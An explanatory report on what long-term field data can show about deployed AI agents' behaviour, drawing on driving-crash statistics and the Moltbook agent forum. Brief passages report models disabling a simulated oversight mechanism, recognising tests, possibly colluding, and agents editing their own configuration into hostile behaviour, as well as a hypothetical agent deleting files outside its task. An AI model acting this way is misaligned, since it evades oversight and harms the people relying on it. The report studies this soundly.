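# Can long-term field data yet show how deployed AI agents behave in society?

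## What field data on AI agents are, and why they are collected

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or calling other software. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which only produces text for somebody to read, an agent can edit a file or place an order, and it may take dozens of such steps before anyone looks at the result. Firms and private users adopted agents widely from about 2025, and some of the companies that build them have since begun to publish analyses of what agents do in ordinary use. So far, long-term field data of this kind show only a little about how agents behave in society. They support some narrow descriptions, such as what the users of one product had it do over a few months, but few claims about trends, causes or society at large.

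There is no settled definition of an AI agent. Defining an agent as an AI system that can use tools follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on advanced AI and its risks, adds the condition that an agent pursues its goals "with little to no human oversight". A coding assistant that waits for approval before every edit is an agent under the first definition but perhaps not under the second. Tool use is easier to record, because software can log it, whereas somebody has to judge how independent a system is.

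### One coding agent over one year

*Field data* are records of AI agents doing real work for real users, as opposed to results from constructed tests. For example, a hypothetical software firm gives a coding agent to 60 of its developers in January, adds more developers through the year, and keeps records until December. The agent reads the firm's code, edits files, runs tests and proposes changes, and the log of this work is field data. If the firm's security team stages an exercise to see whether an attacker could trick the agent, the log of that exercise is not field data, even though the same agent runs on the same machines.

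Field data need not be *longitudinal*. Longitudinal data are repeated observations of the same defined units over time, so the firm has them only if it can follow, say, each developer's copy of the agent from month to month. If it instead draws 1,000 sessions at random each month from whoever was using the agent then, it has a *repeated cross-section*, a set of snapshots of a group whose members may change. Both methods can show a measure rising over twelve months, but the firm needs to follow the same copies to check whether individual copies came to act differently. In a repeated cross-section, the rise may only reflect new developers who set the agent different work.

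A *cohort* is a defined group that a study enrols at a known starting point and follows over time. The 60 developers who got the agent in January form one cohort. A developer who joins in June belongs to a different one, because June is her first month with the agent and the January group's sixth.

Event counts are hard to interpret without a measure of *exposure*, the amount of opportunity for an event. Suppose that 4 times in January and 12 times in December, the agent deleted files nobody had asked it to touch. The count tripled, but developers ran 2,000 sessions in January and 12,000 in December, so the rate fell from 2 per 1,000 sessions to 1 per 1,000. Exposure could also be measured in tool calls. If sessions averaged 20 tool calls in January and only 5 in December, the agent made 40,000 calls in January and 60,000 in December, and the rate per call doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in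 5,000. The right measure depends on what the firm wants to know and can't be determined from the log.

The firm may also notice that deletions are more common when developers let the agent run without approving each step. The size of the job could explain this pattern. Developers may leave the agent alone mostly on large, complicated jobs, and such jobs may lead to more deletions even when developers approve each step. This is *confounding*: a common cause, here the size of the job, makes two things vary together although neither causes the other.

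Even when the firm has measured a rate well, it needs a *comparator* to judge whether that rate is good or bad, meaning other people, systems or periods to compare the agent with. One unwanted deletion per 1,000 sessions could be lower than last spring's rate and still be several times the rate for the firm's own developers working by hand.

### What tests before release leave open

The firm's log is useful even though developers test their agents before release, because what an agent can do differs from how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, under specific conditions. They distinguish these from propensities, which are how a system tends to behave. A test can establish that an agent is able to delete a firm's files, or that it will do so under a given provocation, but these results don't measure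 how often it does so in ordinary work.

A little arithmetic makes the gap visible. Suppose that each session at the firm presents the agent with one kind of situation. Write p(s) for the share of sessions in which situation s arises, and q(s) for the probability that the agent deletes a file once it is in that situation. The rate of deletions per session is then

r = Σ p(s) × q(s),

where the sum runs over every situation that the work throws up. A test estimates q for the situations that its designers built. It gives no information about p. Say the agent deletes files in 15% of tests in which a locked folder blocks its task. At a firm where locked folders get in the way in one session out of 500, this source alone yields 3 deletions per 10,000 sessions. At a firm where they get in the way in one session out of 20, it yields 75. The agent and its test score are the same in both places.

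The estimate of q may also be too low or too high. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often. During an evaluation, for instance, the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 included a remark that its odd task might be a test. If an agent behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, the laboratory figure is too low. But some of the most alarming laboratory results come from prompts that few employers would write. In one experiment in the same report, models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers had told them to reach a goal "at all costs". A figure from that kind of set-up is probably too high for an office.

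Tests also leave out some situations because no tester thought of them. A pop-up advertisement on a website has derailed an agent's whole task. Reliance on out-of-date information may become apparent only in real use, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Bengio and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that this gap matters in practice, though neither was about agents in particular. In the first, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores hardly changed. Because this was an experiment on altered models, it is better evidence against the usual benchmarks than for field records. The second, a medical study, supports the use of field records more directly. It covered more than 300,000 real interactions and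 found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark scores.

Tests are still needed. A year of logs may contain no case of the situation that most worries the firm, but a tester can create it a hundred times in an afternoon, before anyone gets hurt. Field records are needed for p and as a check on q.

Those records were thin for agents when Bengio and colleagues surveyed them in February 2026. They found few systematic evaluations of agents' reliability, and those few followed no common standard. They worried that interacting agents will pass errors to one another, that agents built on the same model will fail in the same way at the same time, and that agents may collude, but they judged the empirical evidence for such failures in deployed systems to be limited. They also considered it unclear how far older research on groups of software agents applies to agents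 built on large language models. Nobody outside the companies had the data to say whether agents were reliable or safe, partly because the companies disclose little about how customers or their own staff use the most advanced systems.

### From machine behaviour to agent behaviour

The idea of observing machines at work, rather than only scoring them, is older than today's agents. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed a field that would study intelligent machines as "a class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology". It modelled this field on ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Ethologists need to know both an animal's physiology and its habitat, and the paper argued that researchers who study machines likewise need to know both the algorithm and the social setting in which it runs.

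Researchers have borrowed four questions about any behaviour from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen. For a coding agent's deletions, the questions are roughly these: what in the prompt or the files triggers a deletion (mechanism); how the agent acquired the behaviour, whether through training or a later update (development); why the behaviour persists, perhaps because customers like a fast agent and developers therefore leave it alone (function); and which earlier designs it comes from (evolution). A firm's log can help answer the first question but contains almost nothing about how training produced the behaviour.

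Rahwan and colleagues also objected that the people who studied machines were mostly the people who had built them, and that they used metrics meant to improve benchmark performance. Such metrics are poorly suited to showing what a machine does across the range of places where people use it. They wanted randomised experiments, causal inference from observational data, and descriptive statistics on whole populations to be central to the field, and pointed out that engineers seldom get formal training in these methods. They also noted that machines can change in a way no animal species does. For example, a software update can spread a change in one driverless car's behaviour to millions of others at once.

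The 2019 proposal used "AI agents" for any algorithm that makes decisions, including credit scoring and automated trading, which is a much wider class than the term now suggests. Later work applied the proposal to agents in the present sense. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts what models can do in principle with what agents do in practice. It argues that a model, like a brain, enables behaviour without determining it, and that memory, tools, other agents and the user also play a part. *AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025) starts from the industry's secrecy and argues that outsiders who cannot inspect a system's code or training can still judge it by its behaviour. Jackson, who co-wrote the 2019 proposal, and his colleagues still described the assessment of AI behaviour as a science "in its infancy". A 2026 textbook chapter, *Studying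 Behavior of Agentic LLMs*, takes the 2019 proposal as its starting point.

The programme has so far produced more laboratory work than field work. Zhang and colleagues open with agents that organise a Valentine's Day party in a simulated village and agents that deceive one another in the party game Werewolf. The findings they tabulate on individual agents come largely from psychological tests, economic games and simulations. The textbook chapter covers ways of studying strategic thinking, moral reasoning and theory of mind (the ability to infer what others believe or want). These subjects are worthwhile, but most such studies observe behaviour in situations a researcher has set up, so they estimate q, as benchmarks do, though more imaginatively.

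### How agents behave and how people change

Long-term studies of people and AI often conflate two questions, how agents behave and how people change through using them. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) address the second question in *Long-term Measurements*, mainly for chatbots. They focus on effects that appear or grow only with continued use, and sort these into socio-affective effects such as loneliness and dependence, cognitive effects such as loss of skill, epistemic effects such as shifts in belief, and clinical effects. They want researchers to treat the model as an intervention, roughly as a medical trial treats a drug, and measure its effects on people. They are wary of giving psychological questionnaires to the model, because those instruments were made for people.

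Mitchell and colleagues describe two studies of this kind. One was a four-week randomised trial that tracked participants' loneliness and their contact with others, and another followed feelings of intimacy towards a chatbot for 12 weeks. Neither would show how often an agent makes errors such as deleting the wrong file.

How an agent behaves and how it affects its users are easy to confuse because the same log can help answer both questions. Suppose the share of sessions in which the firm's developers approve every step falls from nine in ten to two in three over the year. The agent now acts for longer without interruption, but the developers' habits have changed, and at each step the agent may be doing exactly what it did in January. Rahwan and colleagues conceded that separating the influence of machines on people from that of people on machines is partly a convenience of method, since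 most systems involve both. The separation is still useful because the two questions require different data. A study of the agent's behavior has to record the developers' habits as part of the conditions under which it worked. Finding out how the agent affects the developers requires measuring them directly, with skill tests or questionnaires that software logs don't contain. This report is about the agents' behavior.

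### When wide use began

Any start date for the deployment of agents is a matter of judgement. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that covered 67 agents already in use by the end of 2024. They say that commercial interest and deployment rose greatly after January 2025, and they name ChatGPT Agent and Claude 4 among the releases that followed. In February 2026 Anthropic still wrote of "early days", with software engineers well ahead of every other profession in using agents. In a later report on its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic said that the share of projects with signs of coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

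So an unbroken series that began in January 2025 would be 21 months long in October 2026, with most of the activity towards the end. The usable period is probably shorter outside software. The later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people, but only from October 2025 to April 2026. A larger sample from those months would describe them more precisely but would not make the series longer.

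## Matching a claim about agents to the evidence it needs

Whether 21 months of records are enough depends on the claim. The software firm needs only one good log from one afternoon to show that a coding agent can delete a folder nobody asked it to touch. Showing that such deletions are becoming more common requires many months of logs kept in the same way.

### Six grades of claim

Claims about agents' behaviour fall roughly into six grades. The table gives an example of each and the least evidence that would support it.

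| Claim | Example | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This can happen | The agent deleted a folder outside its task | One well-documented case |
| This is how often it happens in one product and period | It did so in 1 of every 1,000 sessions in December | A count of events under a fixed definition, plus the exposure, from all sessions or a random sample |
| It is becoming more common | The rate rose between January and December | The same measurement at several dates, with checks for changes in users, tasks and versions |
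| Agent A does it more than agent B | Agent A deletes more files than agent B | A rate for each agent, under the same definition and for similar work |
| X causes it | Skipping the approval of each step leads to more deletions | Random assignment of X, or another design that rules out rival explanations |
| This is how agents behave across society | Coding agents delete files in 1 of every 1,000 sessions | Rates from a sample that represents all agents in use, including those whose developers publish nothing |

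The grades don't have to be met in order. An experiment at one firm can establish cause and effect there even if nobody knows the national rate.

One case is enough to show that something can happen, however many sessions pass without it. The log must record what the agent did, what permissions it had and what its user had asked for. Automated driving has two well-known examples. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian, and later a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Neither crash showed how often such cars hit people, but *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, notes that the two crashes were enough to shut down the programmes concerned.

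*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a template for claims about frequency: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. At the software firm, the question might be, "Among sessions in which the agent had permission to delete files, how many involved a deletion outside the task, per month?" For most harms from AI, the exposure figure is missing because data on use either do not exist or are not public. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100.

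Claims about trends can easily be wrong even when the exposure is known. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes in 2023 that a person might have reported to the police, and 47 in 2024. But they drove 9.1 million miles in the first year and 40.0 million in the second, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. Even this fall may be due to chance, because the counts are so small. If crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the rate runs from a 62% fall to an 18% rise.

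To compare two agents, the firm needs a rate for each on similar work. If it gives agent A its hardest database jobs and agent B its spelling corrections, A will probably delete more files even if both would do the same thing on the same job. A claim about causes has the same problem when developers choose which jobs run without approval. The firm can avoid this by randomly choosing which sessions need approval, so that large jobs fall into both groups about equally often.

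Claims about society are the hardest to support, and a very large sample from one product does not help much. Anthropic's 400,000 Claude Code sessions come only from people who use Claude Code. People may give other agents different work and permissions, and a million more Claude Code sessions would not show whether they do.

### The evaluation contract

Even when the grade is clear, a data set may be the wrong one for the claim. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often draw comparisons from data collected for another purpose, such as finding defects or satisfying a regulator. They propose that evaluators first write an *evaluation contract*, a statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. It covers the capability claimed, the outcome measured, the exposure, the domain of use, how the data arose, and the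 comparator.

A vendor might announce that its coding agent is safer than a rival's because its own customers reported 40 unwanted deletions last year and the rival's customers reported 90. Such a claim leaves "safer" undefined. An agent that rarely deletes files by mistake can still mishandle passwords, so the figures cover at most one kind of safety. They may not measure even that kind well, because an agent that gives up on half its tasks will delete very little, and the count will also be low if the vendor leaves out files that customers restored.

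Adjusting for exposure can reverse the ranking. If the vendor's 40 deletions came from 1 million sessions and the rival's 90 from 10 million, the rates are 40 and 9 per million sessions, and the rival looks safer. Adjusting for the domain of use can reverse it again, since the rival's customers may mostly build practice projects with little to delete while the vendor's customers clean up old databases. Lin and colleagues treat the domain as part of the claim. A sound claim would therefore specify both the domain and the firms, as in "safer on database work at these firms".

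The comparison also depends on how each company learned of its deletions. If the vendor waits for complaints and the rival scans every session automatically, the rival will find more deletions even if the two agents behave identically. The vendor also chose the comparator, and may have compared its newest release with a version that the rival has since replaced. If the vendor had instead claimed that its agent was safer than a human developer, it would have needed a deletion rate for human developers, which neither company's count provides.

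The contract is a checklist, with no method for working out how much a given mismatch distorts a result, and Lin and colleagues have not tried it on a data set of their own. Driving is their only worked example, and they leave open how well the contract applies to other uses of AI. Their most practical advice is to record exposure from the start of a deployment, because a company that doesn't may never be able to reconstruct it.

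### Three records of automated driving

Automated cars have the longest field record of any deployed AI system. Like coding agents, they act without a person approving each step, though they do not call software tools. California has required reports on their testing since 2014. The public record consists of California's disengagement reports, the federal crash reports and a series of studies based on mileage.

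A disengagement occurs when the safety driver of a test car takes over because of a technical failure or some other concern. Companies with California testing permits report these events each year along with their test miles, which came to more than 9 million between December 2024 and November 2025. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the figures are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Companies choose their own test routes, and a nervous safety driver will take over sooner than a relaxed one. The reports also leave out private roads, other states, simulations and all driving under deployment permits, so they could omit every mile driven by a large commercial service in California.

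The disengagement series also won't support a long trend, because California adopted new rules in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules, which shift reporting to system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. The definition of hard braking that the DMV proposed in February doesn't depend on a safety driver's judgment. The car must slow by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. This is probably a better measure than disengagements, but researchers can't combine it with the previous twelve years of disengagement data to form a single series.

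The federal record consists of crash reports, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required from named companies since 2021. The reports cover crashes in which automation was running at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. NHTSA collects them to find safety defects, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Companies need not disclose how many vehicles they run or how far these travel, so crash rates can't be calculated from the reports alone. A company may also ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the written account of the crash confidential. In June 2025 NHTSA set a minimum level of property damage for reporting minor crashes, which makes counts from before and after that date hard to compare.

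Teoh and colleagues show that a raw count from this source means very little. They began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents once they removed duplicates. They excluded about a quarter of those because they happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, and two more because their narratives were unusable. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 159 of the remaining 736 to the police.

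Analysts can still use crash reports without mileage data to compare the mix of crash types, as Jang (2026) does in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Under every definition Jang tried, the share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.16 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This comparison cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often, because one type's share can fall simply when other types become more common.

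Jang also found that companies' towing practices affect the data. Operators often tow a driverless car that cannot restart itself, even if the damage is light. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes seemed to make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. No reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

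### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo publishes its mileage, so crash rates can be calculated. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2024) combined federal crash reports with 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. Jang reports that the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than for human drivers, and the rate of crashes reported to the police was 55% lower. The injury result rested on only about three crashes, based on the rate of 0.41 per million miles in Waymo's abstract of the study.

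*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) appears to contain the most recent peer-reviewed figures, which cover 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to Waymo's summary, injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent. Waymo (2026) has since reported, outside a journal, 82% fewer crashes with any injury over more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026.

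All of those authors worked for Waymo or relied on its analysis, so the study by Teoh and colleagues matters as an outside check. They posted it as a preprint in July 2026 and have submitted it to a journal. The study is also useful because it deals differently with the main difficulty, under-reporting by humans. Drivers in the United States failed to report more than half of all crashes to the police in 2019, whereas Waymo had to report even scrapes. Kusano and colleagues added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human count. Teoh and colleagues instead removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

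Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. This is good support for a comparative claim about one company's cars in a few cities between 2021 and 2024.

However, the results behind the overall figure varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where its cars had two crashes. If Waymo moved more of its fleet from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall advantage could shrink even if its cars drove the same way in each city. The driving conditions are also only roughly matched. Both sides exclude motorways, but 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, against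 8% of the human ones. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because no mileage data by speed limit exist for either side. Lower speeds might therefore account for part of the difference in rates.

Injury rates are also hard to compare, because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside. In Jang's comparison, 66% of human crashes involved an injury, against 28% of driverless ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the figure was 44%, so empty seats account for about 42% of the gap. The public benefits when fewer people are hurt, but the part of the gap due to empty seats isn't evidence of more careful driving.

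Insurance claims are another measure of outcomes, and they don't depend on how a company words its crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The cars generated 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population, and the gap narrowed by only two percentage points when they were compared with human drivers in new cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo also published that comparison, but agreement between claims and crash reports is stronger evidence than a second analysis of the same reports.

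This evidence doesn't support the general claim that driverless cars are safer than people. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo had a lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers and Cruise had a significantly higher one. The study covered only about a million Waymo miles and three-quarters of a million Cruise miles, and nobody can extend it because Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Analysts can also drop Cruise from the data by accident, because Waymo enters "none" in the federal form's field for the driver, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang shows that filtering for "none" selects 455 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 and one crash from any other company.

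### When the operator supplies the data

The Waymo results rely on mileage and crash reports that Waymo supplied. Teoh and colleagues took both as given, so their results have the same weakness. The wording of a report alone can bias a result. Jang used a language model to classify, from the crash narratives, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car was the striking one, but the model classified it that way in only 7, although its instructions were to go by the points of contact. Companies can also omit information. In 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise, which had failed to fully report a crash involving a pedestrian. And a company whose cars crash often has little reason to volunteer its mileage, so the published rates may come from the better performers.

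Lin and colleagues reply that only the operator has the records, so excluding it would make a rigorous evaluation of many systems impossible. They ask instead for open definitions, outside audits and independent replication. The lack of data on other robotaxi companies supports their argument. Because these companies do not publish driverless mileage, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash.

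The reply shows why the operator has to take part, but gives no reason to believe the operator's numbers. In Waymo's case, arithmetic provides a partial check. At the human rate, 64 crashes would take about 16 million miles. For false reporting alone to explain the result, Waymo would have had to report three times its true mileage or hide about 140 crashes. Neither would be easy, because passengers, other drivers, police and insurers all see some of what happens. A smaller distortion, large enough to turn 55% into 68%, would be much harder to detect. California's new rules make mileage reporting compulsory, which should reduce the dependence on operators' goodwill.

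### What driving has that general-purpose agents lack

Driving has three features that make it easier to study, and general-purpose agents lack all of them to some degree. The first is a standard unit of measurement. Roads differ, but a mile is the same length for every company, and the government estimates how many miles humans drive. Developers of agents can count sessions and tool calls, but these units have no fixed size. One product may finish a task in a single session while another splits it into ten, so the same number of deletions can give the first product ten times as many per session.

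People also largely agree on what a crash is, but three researchers still had to read hundreds of narratives to decide which crashes counted, and all three discussed the disputed cases. Whether an agent's deletion was unwanted depends on what the user intended, which the log may not show. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet or a tactless email is even harder to classify, and there may be no visible damage to alert anyone to it. Public catalogues of incidents with software agents exist, but like the federal crash reports, they don't record exposure, meaning how much the systems were used.

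The lack of a human baseline is probably the hardest problem to fix. Teoh and colleagues could compare Waymo's 64 crashes with 900,509 human-driver crashes from state databases. No similar database exists for files that office workers deleted by mistake, and few employers would want to contribute to one.

Coding agents come closest to having the kind of evidence available for driving. Software firms already record changes to their code by both people and agents, and automatic tests give at least one outcome that doesn't depend on opinion. A firm could therefore compare how often people's and agents' changes break the tests, if it can tell which changes were the agent's and gives both similar work. For an agent that books travel or answers customers' letters, someone would first have to start recording how people do the same work. Differences in rare and severe harms would take longer to establish,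 since even in driving it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate them.

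## Identifying one agent and telling its acts from a person's

One agent is harder to define than one robotaxi, which has a number plate and is still the same car after a software update. "Agent" can refer to a model, one released version of it, a configuration (the instructions, tools, permissions, memory and software around the model), a single running copy, or a copy together with the person who uses it. Anyone who calculates a rate per agent or follows agents over time has to choose one of these units, and the choice can change the result.

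### One log, five units

Suppose the software firm's 12,000 sessions in December, with their 12 unwanted deletions, came from 150 developers who ran 200 copies of the coding agent between them. Every copy used the same model, but the vendor released a new version of the agent on 11 December. Only some developers approved each step.

| Unit | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 deletions in 12,000 sessions | 1 per 1,000 sessions |
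| Version | Old: 8 in 4,000 sessions. New: 4 in 8,000 | 2 per 1,000 against 0.5 per 1,000 |
| Configuration | Without approval: 9 in 3,000 sessions. With approval: 3 in 9,000 | 3 per 1,000 against 0.33 per 1,000 |
| Running copy | 5 of 200 copies deleted something | 2.5% of copies |
| Agent with its user | 2 of 150 developers ran all five of those copies | 1.3% of developers |

Every row is correct. The security team would probably care most about configurations, since it can change permissions. But it would make sense to talk to the two developers before changing anything, because they may have told the agent to clear out old folders. The firm can fill in this table only if its log records the version, the permissions, the copy and the user for every session. Many records hold much less, and a company that sees only the separate requests that customers' software sends to its model may not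 even be able to group them into sessions.

### When a copy becomes a different agent

A developer's copy of an agent may change a great deal between January and December. The vendor might replace the model twice, the developer might connect the agent to a live database, and its memory file might grow from nothing to 40 pages. If the agent deletes more files in December than it did in January, any of these changes could be the reason.

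Some agents can change their own configuration. OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's machine, stores the agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent can edit if it has write permission. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) mentions documented cases in which such edits led to personality drift and hostile behaviour.

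How much a copy can change before it counts as a new unit depends on the claim being tested. A study of whether agents change as their memories fill up has to treat a copy with a growing memory as one unit, but should start a new unit when the vendor replaces the model. A study of the effects of model updates has to treat the copy as the same unit before and after the replacement. In both cases, the firm can give each copy a permanent identifier and keep a dated record of every change to its model, instructions, tools, permissions and memory. It can also decide which changes end a unit before looking at the results, so that an analyst can't split the series wherever the trend looks best.

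### Moltbook and its 1.5 million agents

Researchers have had none of these records for Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and people are only supposed to read. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which describes an ongoing collection of the site's data, reports more than a million registrations in the first week. An owner who runs OpenClaw installs an instruction file from Moltbook. The agent then runs at intervals, on a schedule called its heartbeat, and each time fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it.

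Wiz, a security company, found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the database listed about 1.5 million agents belonging to roughly 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents per account. The site had no rate limit, so one person could register agents in a loop. Journalists at 404 Media found that the same flaw let anyone post as any agent, so even a correct count of the agents would not have shown who wrote a given post.

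Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found a very different ratio in public profiles collected up to 9 March. Owners confirm their agents through an account on the social network X, and all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts in the data had exactly one agent. The researchers concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms.

Part of the gap comes from counting different things. The exposed database listed every registration at the end of January, but only about 121,000 accounts had posted anything by March. The conclusion about bot farms also doesn't follow, because one person can hold many X accounts. About 71% of the owners' accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median owner had no followers. In his early data, Li found that 31% of 22,020 agents had names that came in batches, including 167 variants of "coalition_node". This looks like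 mass registration but doesn't prove it.

Comparing models is impossible for almost all of the site's agents, because only 1.5% name a model in their profiles, and those names are self-reported.

### Li's timing method

Li tried to identify, from timing alone, which accounts acted without a person's prompting. Moltbook originally instructed agents to check the site every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and an owner who tells it to post immediately will disrupt that pattern.

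For each account, Li listed the times of its posts and measured the gaps between them. He left out comments, which often react to what somebody else has written, and ignored gaps of less than a second. He then calculated the *coefficient of variation* (CV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps, s, divided by their mean, m:

CV = s / m.

The CV is zero when all gaps are equal and rises as they become more uneven.

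Two invented accounts each post five times in 16 hours. Account A leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and account B leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, so both have a mean gap of 4 hours. For A, the squared differences from the mean are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of gaps, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation (s) of 0.82 hours. The coefficient of variation (CV) is s divided by the mean, so A's CV is 0.82 / 4 = 0.20. For B, the squared differences are 9, 9, 9 and 81, which add up to 108. The same steps give s = 6 hours and a CV of 1.5.

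Li took a CV below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and a CV above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting, and classed anything in between as mixed. By this rule, A leans autonomous and B leans human. The method needs at least five posts, and only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts made that many in the two weeks of data. Of those, 15.3% leaned autonomous, 54.8% leaned human and 29.9% were mixed. The 1,510 autonomous-leaning accounts were 2.7% of all accounts in the data, and the method cannot classify the 82% that posted too little.

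Li also looked for the earliest posts on six themes that had made headlines, including a crustacean-themed religion and manifestos against humanity. None of these posts came from an account with clearly regular timing.

### What irregular timing can and cannot show

Irregular posting is weak evidence that a person prompted the posts. An agent that posts whenever its owner receives an email will post as irregularly as the emails arrive. If they arrive at random at a constant average rate, the gaps between posts follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. So even with no person prompting the agent, the CV would be about 1, which is Li's threshold for human prompting.

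Even an agent with a strict four-hour heartbeat can fail the test, because it may not post at every heartbeat. If it posts with probability p at each heartbeat, independently of the others, the CV of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats has a CV of 0.71 and counts as mixed. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous.

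Moltbook also changed the schedule during Li's two weeks. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's instruction files and found that the heartbeat interval fell from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every heartbeat for 40 hours before the change and 40 hours after it would have 10 gaps of four hours and 80 of half an hour. Its CV would be 1.24, so the method would class this fully automatic account as human-leaning. A site shutdown could have the same effect. One 44-hour gap after three days of four-hour gaps gives a CV of about 1.5, and the steps that Li lists would not remove that gap.

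Real accounts show the same problem. Of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 99 had a CV above 0.7, the threshold they set for irregular timing. The busiest had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too short for a person to type anything. They counted comments as well as posts, so this isn't an exact test of Li's version, but it shows that software's timing can be very irregular.

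The opposite error is just as easy to produce. A person can write an advertisement and set a program to post it every four hours, and the account will have a CV near zero. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat in this way. His data also contain accounts that were automatic but not autonomous in any interesting sense. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first ten days, nearly all of them on 5 February, and their comments on the same post were typically 12 seconds apart. Somebody was probably running a script, so an average over all comments from that period would partly describe that person's script.

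Li did not know for certain whether a person was directing any given account, so he used the shutdown after the security breach as a check. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and reset every agent's login, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. It is unclear how this 36.9% relates to the 54.8% that leaned human. Li takes the result as confirmation that accounts run by people came back first. But he also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, which he explains by saying that heartbeat agents resumed before their owners returned. The check could not have failed if either order of return counts as confirmation.

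The timing of the shutdown is doubtful too. Li dates it from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. A separate study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), counted 19,753 active accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly closed. A restart at 13:25 on 2 February would fit both the 44 hours and that count, and would mean that the "first six hours" began a day late.

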